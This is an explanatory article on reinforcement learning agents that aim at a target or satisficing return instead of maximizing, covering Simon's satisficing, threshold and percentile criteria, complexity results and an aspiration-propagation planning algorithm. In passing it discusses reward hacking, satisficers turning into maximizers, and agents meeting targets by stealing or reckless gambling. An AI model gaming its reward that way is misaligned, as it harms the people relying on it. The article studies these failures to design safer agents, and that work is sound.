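# Reinforcement learning that aims at a target return instead of the maximum

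## What it means to aim at a return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from experience how to act in a series of situations. The program, called an agent, receives a number called a reward after each action. Most training methods look for the behaviour that produces the largest total reward. A smaller body of work gives the agent a target for that total, which can be an exact value, a range, or a level that counts as good enough. An agent that is supposed to average five but averages eight has made an error, and methods for planning, learning and testing have to account for that.

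### States, actions and values

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), builds the subject on a mathematical model called the Markov decision process (MDP), introduced in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. An MDP consists of states (the situations the agent can be in), actions, and the probability of each next state and reward given the current state and action. "Markov" means that each state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

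In a small example task, an agent buys apples at a market with a corner stall and a farm stall. It always starts at the corner stall, where it can take two loose apples or queue for a net of four. If it takes the loose apples, it always reaches the farm stall in time. If it queues, it finds the farm stall shut half the time, and the trip ends. When the farm stall is open, the agent can take a bag of two apples or a crate of six, and then the trip ends. The reward at each stall is the number of apples bought there.

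One trip is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return, or total. A policy is a rule that sets which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The task has four policies in which the agent never chooses at random.

| Policy | Possible totals | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Grab, then bag | 4 | 4 |
| Grab, then crate | 8 | 8 |
| Queue, then bag | 4 or 6, equally likely | 5 |
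| Queue, then crate | 4 or 10, equally likely | 7 |

Two functions summarize how good a policy is. The state value V(s) is the expected sum of rewards from state s onward if the agent follows the policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected sum if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the two together:

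V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next, and r is the reward for that transition. Because each value depends only on the values of later states, we can calculate them backwards from the end of the episode. If a policy always picks the bag at the farm stall, the open farm stall is worth 2, so queueing at the corner stall is worth 4 + ½ · 2 = 5 and grabbing is worth 2 + 2 = 4. If a policy always picks the crate, the farm stall is worth 6, queueing is worth 7, and grabbing is worth 8. The better action at the corner stall therefore depends on what the agent will do later. To find the best policy, we replace the average over actions in the first line with a maximum, V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a). The same backward calculation then gives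 "grab, then crate", with a value of 8.

Many tasks have no natural end, and their rewards could add up without limit. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it is delayed. The return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, and the second line of the Bellman equation gets a γ in front of V(s′). The choice of γ can change which policy is best. At γ = 0.9, "grab, then crate" is worth 7.4 and "queue, then crate" 6.7, but below γ = ⅔ "queue, then crate" is worth more. Discounting also makes a target harder to interpret, because "queue, then bag" yields five apples on average but has a discounted return of 4.9 at γ = 0.9. In short episodes it is simplest to leave γ at 1.

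Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) uses the same equations without adopting this hypothesis. It replaces the reward with one or more evaluation metrics, which are measured quantities such as the number of apples in stock, and does not assume that a higher value is better. V and Q still predict how much of each quantity the agent will end up with, and the user decides separately how much is desirable.

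### Three kinds of agent

A *maximizer* seeks the highest expected return. In the market it grabs, takes the crate and comes home with eight apples.

A *satisficer* seeks an expected return of at least n. With n = 5, every policy in the table except "grab, then bag" qualifies, including the maximizer's.

An *aspiring agent* seeks an expected return equal to n or within a given range around it. That value or range is its aspiration. With n = 5, only "queue, then bag" qualifies among the four policies, but an agent that can randomize has more options. For example, it can grab, then at the farm stall take the crate with probability ¼ and the bag otherwise, which gives an average of 2 + ¼ · 6 + ¾ · 2 = 5. Any mixture of these two policies also averages five. The aspiration must be achievable. Every policy in this market averages between four and eight apples, so none can meet an aspiration of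 nine. The aspiration applies only to the average, and no single trip under either policy ends with exactly five apples.

SatisfIA, a research project on agents that meet constraints instead of maximizing an objective, defines a maximizer as an agent whose decision algorithm takes an objective function as given and searches for the action with the highest predicted value. An agent that aims at a target return is therefore not a maximizer merely because some function peaks at the policy it chose. One can always write down such a function afterwards, for example one that equals 1 for that policy and 0 for every other, so without the condition on the algorithm every agent would count as a maximizer. This seems right to me as a matter of definition, but it makes such agents harder to audit, because a record of an agent's actions, such as its purchases, may not reveal how it computed them.

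### Simon's satisficing

The word "satisficing" comes from Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) objected to the economists' picture of a person who knows every option, computes the consequences of each and picks the best. He saw no evidence that people do, or even can do, such computations in situations of any complexity. In his alternative, the payoff takes only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and the person searches for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

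Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next, so he needs a price at which to say yes. This is the plainest of Simon's several answers to the objection that a rational seller would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Looking for an acceptable option can also take far less effort than looking for the best one. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ variations. When he searched two such positions for a clearly winning line instead of the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations.

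Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), defines satisficing as forming an aspiration about how good an option should be and ending the search at the first option that meets it. The satisficer of reinforcement learning differs in two ways. First, Simon's rule selects one option, the first good enough one found, whereas the condition "expected return of at least n" admits every policy that meets the level and offers no way to choose among them. Second, Simon's decision makers satisfice because they cannot find the optimum, whereas the designer of an aspiring agent may be able to compute the optimum and prefer to avoid it.

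### Why anyone would want less than the maximum

The most common reason to aim at a target return instead of the maximum is that a reward is an imperfect proxy for what people want. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture pieces and still lose the game. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly in a way its designers did not intend, and Goodhart's law when a measure stops being a good measure because someone optimizes for it.

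Aiming for the maximum should be especially dangerous because it selects for flaws in the measure. Suppose the household scores its shopping agent by the number of apples on the receipt. On ordinary trips the receipt is a fair guide, and a receipt for six apples probably means the agent brought home six. To get a receipt for 500 apples, the agent has to spend the rent money, buy a wholesaler's rotten stock, or find a till that counts each apple many times. A maximizer picks the trip with the highest count, so any flaw that inflates a trip's count makes that trip more likely to be chosen. Asking for about five apples removes that pressure. This argument assumes that the receipt is reasonably reliable at ordinary levels. If a receipt for five apples is as unreliable as one for 500, a modest target helps little.

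SatisfIA's members go further and suspect that nobody can write down an objective that would be safe for a very capable AI system to maximize. They point to the long disagreement over what is valuable, and to the difficulty of turning values into something computable and of checking that a system follows a complicated formula. They fairly describe the resulting ban on maximizing as a working hypothesis and ask readers to accept it for the sake of argument.

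Some quantities also have a right amount. A household wants enough apples for the week, and a thermostat should keep a room at a set temperature. Dima and colleagues give the example of buying ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any mixture, for at most one euro each. They express this goal as a region of acceptable totals, so they need no exchange rate between fruit and money. An agent rewarded for ending up close to ten would still be a maximizer, because it would maximize closeness to ten, and it could always gain by becoming more certain of its total. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent with a capped payoff for paperclips that obsessively counts the ones it has already made.

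Finally, many policies can meet the same target. Both ways of averaging five apples described above do so, but one yields four or six apples and the other four or eight. If the fridge holds six, the first is the better choice. A maximizer in this market has no such choice, since only one policy reaches eight. Dima and colleagues use this freedom to apply safety criteria that steer the agent towards cautious behaviour.

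Armstrong's main objection is that nothing in a satisficer's goal rules out maximizing, and that becoming a maximizer may even be its easiest way to reach the required level. An exact target rules out maximizing the targeted quantity, but it does not restrict how the agent reaches the target, so an agent can average five apples by stealing them.

### Fixed goals and moving benchmarks

Papers use "aspiration" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In the work of SatisfIA and of Dima and colleagues, an aspiration is a goal that the user sets, and success means meeting it. The number the agent works with may still change during an episode. Suppose an agent with an aspiration of five apples has queued and now holds four. It needs only one more on average, and the farm stall is open half the time, so it should aim for two when the stall is open to keep its expected total at five.

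In other work, an aspiration is a benchmark that the agent adjusts from its own experience in order to earn more. In Simon's account, the level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. His house seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in, until he accepts one. Simon allowed in his Nobel lecture that, in the long run, choice with such adapting levels might be equivalent to optimal choice once the cost of search is included. An agent of this sort can therefore end up close to a maximizer, and the reasons for avoiding the maximum don't support using it. SatisfIA's glossary distinguishes its own use of "aspiration" from this one because the project assumes no underlying quantity that the agent should increase.

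### Where the idea comes from

Simon took the aspiration level from psychology, where Kurt Lewin and others had studied it, and brought it into economics in the 1950s. In operations research, which grew out of military planning in the Second World War, analysts could either simplify a problem until they were able to compute its optimum or keep it realistic and accept a solution that was good enough. In machine learning, targets became more prominent through offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from logged episodes without acting itself. The Decision Transformer of 2021 is a neural network that takes a desired return as an input and produces actions to go with it. Safety researchers were already arguing about satisficing agents in 2011, the year of Armstrong's post. In 2023 Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and his intern Clément Dumas began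 rewriting standard learning algorithms to aim at a given return. They ran into difficulties that had more to do with learning than with aspirations, and Heitzig turned to planning in environments whose rules the agent already knows. That work grew into SatisfIA, and the 2024 paper by Dima and colleagues came out of the same line of research.

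## Choosing what counts as hitting the target

An aspiration of five apples, as described so far, limits only the average over many trips. But a household that needs eight apples for a pie on Sunday cares about one particular trip, and an agent can average eight apples while coming home with none half the time. The designer therefore has to decide whether the target applies to the expected return, the chance of reaching some level, or several features of the return distribution at once. Each choice allows behaviour that another would rule out.

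### What each criterion allows

Suppose the agent visits a stall twice. On each visit it can buy a net of four apples, or spend the same money on a raffle ticket that has an equal chance of winning ten apples or nothing. On the second visit it knows whether its first ticket won. If it never chooses at random, it can produce only the five distributions of total apples below.

| Policy | Possible totals | Expected total | Chance of 8 or more | Chance of 14 or more |
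|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net twice | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Net, then raffle | 4 or 14, equally likely | 9 | ½ | ½ |
| Protect a win: raffle, then net after a win or raffle after a loss | 0 (¼), 10 (¼), 14 (½) | 9.5 | ¾ | ½ |
| Press a win: raffle, then raffle after a win or net after a loss | 4 (½), 10 (¼), 20 (¼) | 9.5 | ½ | ¼ |
| Raffle twice | 0 (¼), 10 (½), 20 (¼) | 10 | ¾ | ¼ |

Requiring the expected return to equal a given value constrains single trips very little. With a target of nine, the agent may play "net, then raffle". It may also toss a coin at the start between "net twice" and "raffle twice", in which case one trip in eight ends with twenty apples and one in eight with none. Always playing "raffle twice", the maximizer's policy, misses the target only because its average is one apple too high. This criterion is attractive because the expected total is the sum of the expected rewards,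 so the Bellman equation applies unchanged and an agent that knows the rules can plan for the target step by step.

If the designer accepts any expected return in an interval, say from 8.5 to 9.5, three of the five policies qualify on their own. With an exact target of 8.7, the agent would have to randomize among policies, because none in the table averages 8.7. An interval also allows for small errors in the agent's estimates. It has to end below the maximum, because an interval from 9 to 10 would let "raffle twice" back in.

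An interval for the expected return is easily confused with an interval for the return itself. "Raffle twice" averages ten apples, which is within the interval of eight to ten, but half of its trips end with none or twenty. "Net twice" ends within the interval on every trip. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* makes the same distinction for costs averaged over time. One constraint keeps the expected average cost below a limit, and the other keeps the actual average cost below it with probability one. The two are equivalent in some classes of MDP, but in many non-trivial problems they have different feasible policies and different optimal policies.

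Under the threshold criterion, the designer fixes a level V, and the agent maximizes the probability that its return is at least V, regardless of the average. With V = 8, the best policy is "net twice", which always succeeds, while the maximizer's two tickets succeed only ¾ of the time. With V = 14, "net, then raffle" and "protect a win" tie for best at ½, while the maximizer succeeds only ¼ of the time. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) gives an everyday case in which this criterion is clearly the right one: someone who must not be late may do better to walk than to wait for the bus, even if the bus is faster on average. If walking always takes 30 minutes, and the bus takes 15 minutes four times in five and 40 minutes otherwise, the bus averages 20 minutes, but a traveller with 35 minutes left should walk. The criterion sets no upper limit on the return, however, so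 a policy that brought home 500 apples would succeed just as well as one that brought home 14.

The designer can also require a success probability of at least α instead of the highest possible one. Xu and Mannor, in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, use this requirement as a constraint and choose the policy with the highest expected return among those that meet it. For V = 14 and α = ¼, the best policy is again "raffle twice". For α = ½ it is "protect a win". For α = 0.4 the agent does best by playing "protect a win" with probability 0.6 and "raffle twice" otherwise, which averages 9.7 apples. Randomizing helps here because it lets the agent meet the requirement exactly. It never helps an agent that only maximizes the threshold probability, since the success rate of a mixture is a weighted average of its parts' success rates and cannot exceed the best of them. A reliability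 requirement therefore doesn't by itself stop the agent from maximizing. That depends on the second criterion, and Xu and Mannor's is to maximize expected return.

Several such requirements together determine much of the distribution. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) studies requirements that must all hold at once, such as a journey taking less than d₁ in at least half of cases and less than a longer time d₂ in 95 per cent. In the market, a designer could require eight apples on ¾ of trips and fourteen on half of them. Only "protect a win" meets both requirements, and no mixture of it with another policy does.

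Another way to constrain the distribution is to fix the variance along with the mean. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) studies whether a policy exists with a given expected return and a variance equal to, or at most, a given value. The two policies that average 9.5 apples have variances of 32.75 ("protect a win") and 42.75 ("press a win"), so a cap of 35 separates them. Variance counts twenty apples as a deviation, just as it counts zero apples. In *Risk-Averse Optimization of Total Rewards in Markovian Models Using Deviation Measures*, Baier, Piribauer and Starke consider agents that maximize the expected total minus a penalty for variance. They note that after a good start, the best such policies have to minimize expected future reward, because every further gain pushes the total further from its average. This would be strange behavior for an investor who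 only dislikes losses, but a designer who regards overshooting as an error would want it.

### The best action depends on the total so far

Under the threshold criterion with a target of fourteen apples, the agent's best choice on the second visit depends on how many apples it already holds. If it holds four, only a winning ticket can bring it to fourteen, so it should choose the ticket. If it holds ten, the net will certainly bring it to fourteen, while a ticket does so only half the time, so it should choose the net. If it holds none, it cannot reach fourteen.

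The MDP as described has one state for all three situations, "second visit", because the stall and its prices are the same in each. Under the threshold criterion that state is not Markov, because the agent's chance of success also depends on the apples in hand. The remedy is to add them to the state. It is equivalent, and often neater, to add the number g of apples still missing. Let pₖ(s, g) be the highest probability of collecting at least g more in the k steps that remain, starting from state s. Then

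p₀(s, g) = 1 if g ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

pₖ(s, g) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · pₖ₋₁(s′, g − r(s, a, s′))

Each reward reduces the amount still missing, and the agent succeeds if nothing is missing at the end. When the reward is random, as in the raffle, winning and losing lead to different next states. With one visit left, the recursion gives a success probability of 0 if fourteen apples are missing, ½ if ten are and 1 if four are. At the start, choosing the net leaves ten missing, which gives ½. The ticket leaves four missing after a win and fourteen after a loss, which also gives ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½. With a target of eight, the net leaves four missing, so success is certain. The ticket succeeds after a win and has a ½ chance after a loss, so its success probability is ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = ¾.

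This is the Bellman equation for a different task, which Xu and Mannor construct explicitly. Each of its states pairs an original state with an accumulated reward, and its only reward is 1 at the end if the accumulated reward has reached V. An agent that plans this way is still a maximizer in SatisfIA's sense, but it maximizes the probability of success.

In the raffle task the agent could reach ½ without looking at its apples, by always playing "net, then raffle". Xu and Mannor give a small example where the agent does better by keeping track of its reward. The first step adds or subtracts 1 with equal chance, whatever the agent does. On the second step the agent can take 0 for certain, or a gamble that adds 1 or subtracts 2 with equal chance. The target is a total of at least 0. The agent succeeds half the time if it always takes the certain 0 or always gambles, but ¾ of the time if it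 gambles only when the first step subtracted 1. Xu and Mannor also prove that the agent needs to remember only its accumulated reward to have the best possible chance of reaching the target.

Discounting makes it harder to track how much return the agent still needs. With discount factor γ, an agent that needs a return of g and receives a reward of r then needs a discounted return of (g − r)/γ from the next step on. These targets don't stay on a fixed grid, and the number of possible values multiplies with each step. Boda, Filar and colleagues (2004), in *Stochastic Target Hitting Time and the Problem of Early Retirement*, study an investor who can move a pension fund among three Australian investment options once a year and wants the best chance of exceeding a target by a given date. They define the state as the current wealth and the current target, and prove that some deterministic policy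 that depends only on this state and the year is optimal. The number of points their exact algorithm must evaluate grows exponentially with the horizon, so they propose an approximation that computes the success probability only for a fixed list of target values and interpolates between them.

The mathematics of the discounted case with no fixed end is older. White's *Minimising a threshold probability in discounted Markov decision processes* (1993) derives the optimality equation, proves that an optimal stationary policy exists (one that applies the same rule at every step), and describes algorithms for finding it. Ohtsubo and Toyonaga (2004), in *Equivalence classes for optimizing risk models in Markov decision processes*, sort eight versions of the problem into two classes and find that earlier work, including White's and a 1999 paper by Wu and Lin, dealt with only one of them. White also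 estimates the error in his repeated approximation, but Toyonaga and Nakao (2000), in *Numerical Enclosure for the Optimal Threshold Probability in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this estimate can't be computed. They run the approximation from two starting points to get lower and upper bounds on the true probability. A designer who promises a 95 per cent chance of success needs such bounds, because an approximation of unknown accuracy doesn't support the promise.

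### How much computation it takes

Adding the accumulated reward to the state lets ordinary planning methods apply, but it can make the model enormous. With T steps and whole-number rewards between −K and K, Xu and Mannor need about 2TK copies of every original state. If K is a million, it takes only seven digits to write but creates millions of copies. Computer scientists call an algorithm pseudo-polynomial if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the numbers in its input but exponentially with the number of digits.

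Xu and Mannor also proved that a fundamentally faster method is unlikely to exist. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem as an MDP. In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to decide whether some selection has a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most W. No fast general method is known. The problem is NP-complete, and either every problem in that large family has a fast method or none does. In the MDP, the agent meets the items one at a time. Skipping an item gives no reward. Taking an item of weight w gives a reward equal to its value, but with probability 1 − 1/2ʷ the agent also receives a penalty so large that it cannot reach the target. The probabilities of avoiding the penalty multiply, so an agent that takes items of total weight w avoids it every time with probability 1/2ʷ. A policy that collects at least V with probability at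 least 1/2ᵂ therefore exists exactly when a suitable selection exists.

Rounding the rewards to a coarse grid shortens the calculation. Xu and Mannor show that the resulting policy reaches V at least as often as any policy reaches V + ε, where ε depends on the grid. In many tasks, rounding barely lowers the guaranteed probability of success. In the raffle task it can halve it, because the best chance of reaching fourteen apples is ½ but the best chance of reaching 14.5 is only ¼. Before rounding, a designer should check whether the success probability drops sharply just above the target.

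Haase and Kiefer classified how hard it is to keep a total cost within a budget with a given probability, when costs are non-negative integers. The budget condition can combine several inequalities, so it can also require the total to fall between a minimum and a maximum. They distinguished problems where the plan is fixed and only chance decides what happens from problems where the agent still has choices. They also considered whether the process can return to an earlier state.

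| | No loops | Loops allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | PP-complete | In PSPACE |
| Agent has choices | PSPACE-complete | EXP-complete |

PP is roughly the class of problems that ask whether at least half of a huge number of possible outcomes have some property. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and EXP contains the problems it can solve in exponential time. "Complete" means at least as hard as anything else in the class. The first entry in the table means that an auditor checking the probability of staying on budget faces a problem at least as hard as the knapsack problem, even with a fixed policy and no loops. The last entry is the most severe, because mathematicians have proved that EXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm but only suspect this of NP-complete problems.

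These results describe the worst case, and they depend on numbers that are large compared with the number of digits needed to write them. An agent that buys a few dozen apples only has to track a few dozen totals. Haase and Kiefer note that costs above the largest number in the budget condition don't need to be tracked, so a modest target keeps the enlarged model small. Several groups have also worked on faster practical methods. For example, *Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, by Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, presents new algorithms for the model that Yu, Lin and Yan introduced in 1998, in which the agent maximizes the probability that its total cost stays within a threshold.

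The long-run average reward is much easier to handle than the total. Early rewards have no effect on an average over an endless run, so the agent doesn't need to keep track of what it has earned. The average depends only on the part of the model in which the agent finally settles. According to Xu and Mannor, Filar, Krass and Ross used this fact in 1995 to turn the probability of reaching a target average into the probability of entering particular groups of states. Randour and colleagues list the problem with a single such constraint as solvable in polynomial time.

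For several percentile constraints on totals, if no reward is negative, Randour and colleagues' algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the model and exponential in the size of the query, which is tolerable when a designer sets three or four conditions on a large model. If rewards can be positive or negative and the constraints concern several quantities, the problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. For discounted totals, nobody knows whether an exact algorithm exists, but Randour and colleagues give one that may be wrong only within an arbitrarily small margin around the thresholds.

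Their constraints also hold separately, not jointly. Suppose one path always yields apples and another always yields oranges, and the designer demands apples on half of the trips and oranges on half. The agent can meet both demands by tossing a coin to choose a path, without ever bringing home both fruits on the same trip. Randomizing is unavoidable here, unlike with a single threshold. A designer who wants both fruits on the same trip has to set a constraint on the joint event.

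The problem is even harder when the agent cannot observe the state directly. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) studies criteria that depend only on the distribution of the return. It shows that deciding whether such a criterion can reach a threshold is PSPACE-hard even over a fixed number of steps, provided that the criterion distinguishes certain success from nearly certain success. The proof uses a task with only two possible returns, so the hardness does not come from large numbers, and tracking the accumulated reward cannot remove it. Without a limit on the number of steps, no general algorithm exists, which the paper proves by reducing the halting problem for a simple kind of computer to this question. Most agents in practice see only part of their surroundings, so their designers will have to rely on approximations.

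### Gambling when behind

Xu and Mannor cite studies of everyday decisions which found that people think of risk mainly as failing to reach a goal they had set. The threshold criterion matches that idea well, but it has serious defects as a restraint on an agent. The oldest results on the subject show one of them. In the game red-and-black, a gambler with a fortune below 1 wants to reach exactly 1. He may stake any amount he has, and he wins the stake with probability w and loses it otherwise. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) recounts Dubins and Savage's proof that if w is less than ½, the gambler should play boldly, which means staking everything he has, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less.

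Suppose a gambler has $25, needs $100, and wins each bet with probability 0.4. With bold play, he stakes all $25 and, if he wins, all $50, so he reaches $100 with probability 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16. If he stakes $5 at a time, his chance of ever reaching $100 is about 0.2 per cent, because every bet loses money on average and he has to make many bets. Bold play leaves him with $16 on average, less than the $25 he started with, so a gambler who maximized his expected money would not bet.

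In *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*, a man must repay a loan shark to survive, so the threshold criterion is the correct one for him. Bold play is optimal in any primitive casino whose bets are fair or worse, as long as the debt stays fixed. Chen, Shepp and Zame found that it can stop being optimal if the debt grows with every bet, even though a growing debt would seem to favor haste.

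An artificial agent that misses its shopping target is not in the debtor's position, but the threshold criterion makes it act as if it were. Suppose the agent has four apples on its second visit, needs fourteen, and finds no raffle. A dealer offers a bet that yields ten apples one time in a hundred and otherwise takes 200 apples from the household's store. The agent accepts because the net gives it no chance of reaching fourteen and the bet gives it a 1% chance, even though the bet loses about 198 apples on average. An agent whose expected total had to lie between eight and nine could not accept the bet, because nothing on this last visit would make up the loss.

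The criterion also does not distinguish between actions in two common situations. When the target is out of reach, every action has zero probability of success, so an agent that holds no apples on its second visit is indifferent between the net, the raffle and the dealer. The agent is indifferent again once the target is safely met. For instance, Boda and colleagues' conditions for an optimal policy restrict what the investor does only until the total passes the target. If some available actions are harmful, the designer needs a further rule to exclude them in both situations.

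Adding more percentile constraints partly fixes this. If the designer also requires at least four apples on every trip, that rules out the dealer's bet and "protect a win", which sometimes ends with none, but still allows "net, then raffle". However, each constraint adds only one more threshold, and the agent remains indifferent to differences in return between thresholds. It will accept any loss that doesn't take it below the next one. A constraint on the mean or the variance does respond to the size of every loss, but it allows a large loss if it is rare enough.

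The threshold criterion also tolerates any excess, which a ceiling on the return would prevent. Haase and Kiefer's budget conditions allow a ceiling, and in the market a window of eight to ten apples selects "net twice". But an agent that maximizes its probability of landing in the window has a reason to keep counting endlessly, like Armstrong's paperclip agent. Requiring a probability of at least 95 per cent removes that reason. It also leaves many policies open, and if the designer chooses among them by maximizing the expected return, as Xu and Mannor do, the agent will use the entire 5 per cent allowance for missing the window to chase more apples.

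## Planning for one target when the environment is known

Planning for the threshold criterion took a lot of computation because the agent had to track how many apples it had. An agent that only needs its expected total to equal the target can plan with less computation. It runs two ordinary backward calculations over the original states, and while acting it remembers one extra number, the target for the rest of the episode. Dima and colleagues prove that a general form of this method works. The method requires a model of the task that lists every state, action and transition probability.

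### Which totals the agent can reach

Before the episode starts, the agent computes the highest expected total H and the lowest expected total L that any policy can reach from each state, and after each action:

H(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + H(s′)], with H(s) = maxₐ H(s, a)

L(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + L(s′)], with L(s) = minₐ L(s, a)

L and H are both 0 once the episode has ended. The feasibility interval of a state s runs from L(s) to H(s), and that of an action a in s runs from L(s, a) to H(s, a). No policy can average a return above H(s) or below L(s) from s. Every average in between is reachable, because the agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose between the maximizing and the minimizing policy.

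Suppose an agent starts at home and can buy apples at a market. It can walk there, which always works. It can take the bus, which arrives before closing time with probability ⅔ and otherwise brings the agent home with nothing. It can also stay at home. At the market, it buys one or two packs of three apples each.

| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total |
|---|---|---|
| At the market: one pack | 3 | 3 |
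| At the market: two packs | 6 | 6 |
| At home: walk | 3 | 6 |
| At home: take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| At home: stay | 0 | 0 |

The market's interval is therefore 3 to 6, and the starting state's interval is 0 to 6. The household asks for 2.5 apples on average.

### One step of the algorithm

An agent in state s with a reachable target E(s) proceeds as follows.

1. For each action a, it moves the target to the nearest point of the action's interval and stores the result as E(s, a). This is called clipping. A target that already lies in the interval stays where it is.
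2. It picks an action a⁻ with E(s, a⁻) ≤ E(s) and an action a⁺ with E(s, a⁺) ≥ E(s). These can be the same action.
3. It takes a⁺ with probability p = [E(s) − E(s, a⁻)] / [E(s, a⁺) − E(s, a⁻)], and a⁻ otherwise. If both action targets equal E(s), any probability will do.
4. For the action a that it takes, it computes the relative position of the target in the action's interval, λ = [E(s, a) − L(s, a)] / [H(s, a) − L(s, a)]. If the interval is a single point, it uses λ = ½.
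5. When it sees the next state s′, it puts the new target at the same relative position there: E(s′) = L(s′) + λ · [H(s′) − L(s′)].

The agent can always find a suitable pair in step 2. Some action has an upper end of H(s), which is at least E(s), so clipping cannot lower its target below E(s). The same argument with L(s) gives an action whose target is at most E(s).

At home, taking the bus keeps the target of 2.5, because 2.5 lies between 2 and 4. Walking gets a target of 3 and staying gets 0. If the agent pairs staying with walking, it walks with probability 5/6, because 2.5 lies 5/6 of the way from 0 to 3. When it walks, it arrives at the market with a target of 3 and buys one pack.

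If the agent pairs staying with taking the bus, taking the bus meets the target exactly, so p is 1 and the agent always takes it. The target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If the bus arrives in time, the new target lies a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75, and the agent buys two packs with probability ¼ and one pack otherwise. If the bus is late, the only possible target is 0. The average return is ⅔ · 3.75 = 2.5, which equals the original target.

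With a target of 3.5, walking and taking the bus could both keep the target unchanged, and the agent could choose between them with a coin toss. After walking, it would aim for 3.5 at the market. After a successful bus ride, it would aim for 5.25 to make up for trips when the bus is late.

Clipping has a side effect when no chosen action has the target inside its interval. The agent then randomizes between an action whose best result is below the target and one whose worst result is above it. It behaves like a maximizer for the rest of the episode if it takes the first action, and like a minimizer if it takes the second. This is harmless in the market example, where minimizing means buying three apples, but it could be dangerous in other tasks.

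### Why the average comes out right

The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. The claim is that an agent in state s with a reachable target E(s) collects E(s) on average from there on. When the episode has ended, the only reachable target is 0 and the agent collects nothing more, so the claim holds. Now take an earlier state s and assume the claim for every state that can follow it. If the agent takes action a, its expected total is

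Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + E(s′)]

= Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + (1 − λ) · L(s′) + λ · H(s′)]

= (1 − λ) · L(s, a) + λ · H(s, a)

= E(s, a)

The first line uses the assumption about later states, and the second inserts the rescaled target. Splitting r into (1 − λ)r and λr turns the sum into the two Bellman equations, which give the third line. The fourth line is the definition of λ. Step 3 mixes the two actions so that (1 − p) · E(s, a⁻) + p · E(s, a⁺) = E(s). Since λ is between 0 and 1, the new target also lies inside the next state's interval, so the agent can repeat the procedure from there.

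The agent doesn't need to subtract the apples it has just received from its target, because L(s, a) and H(s, a) include the reward for the current action and L(s′) and H(s′) don't. In the earlier market with a corner stall and a farm stall, for example, queueing has an interval of 5 to 7, so an agent that queues with an aspiration of 5.5 has λ = ¼. If the farm stall is open, its interval is 2 to 6 and the target becomes 3. Including the four apples from the net, the total averages 4 + ½ · 3 = 5.5.

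Dima and colleagues show that any rule for passing a target along, not only clipping and rescaling, works if it meets two conditions. First, the action targets must be reachable, and the agent must be able to mix the actions so that their targets average to the state's target. Second, the targets for the next states must be reachable, and together with the rewards they must average to the action's target. A designer could replace the clipping in step 1 with rescaling, so that each action's target has the same relative position in its interval as the state's target has in its own. The agent would then rarely go to the end of an interval, but its totals would vary more. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and should end with one. With clipping, it buys an apple on exactly one day. With rescaling, each action's target is half an apple away from the state's target,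 so the agent tosses a coin on both days and ends with zero or two apples half the time.

A 1996 result by Feinberg and Sonin, which Dima and colleagues use, implies that for every policy with memory, some policy without memory has the same expected total, so the agent doesn't strictly need to remember its target. Propagation is still convenient because the agent computes its choice only for the states it visits. The preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions, and each decision takes time proportional to the number of actions.

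### A range instead of a single number

If the household accepts any average from 2 to 3, the agent carries a target interval. For each action, it shifts the state's target interval as little as possible to fit inside the action's feasibility interval, shrinking it only if the feasibility interval is narrower. It then picks one action whose shifted interval has a midpoint at or below that of the state's interval, and one whose midpoint is at or above it. It chooses randomly between them, with probabilities that make the average midpoint equal the state's. When it sees the next state, it rescales both ends of the chosen action's interval.

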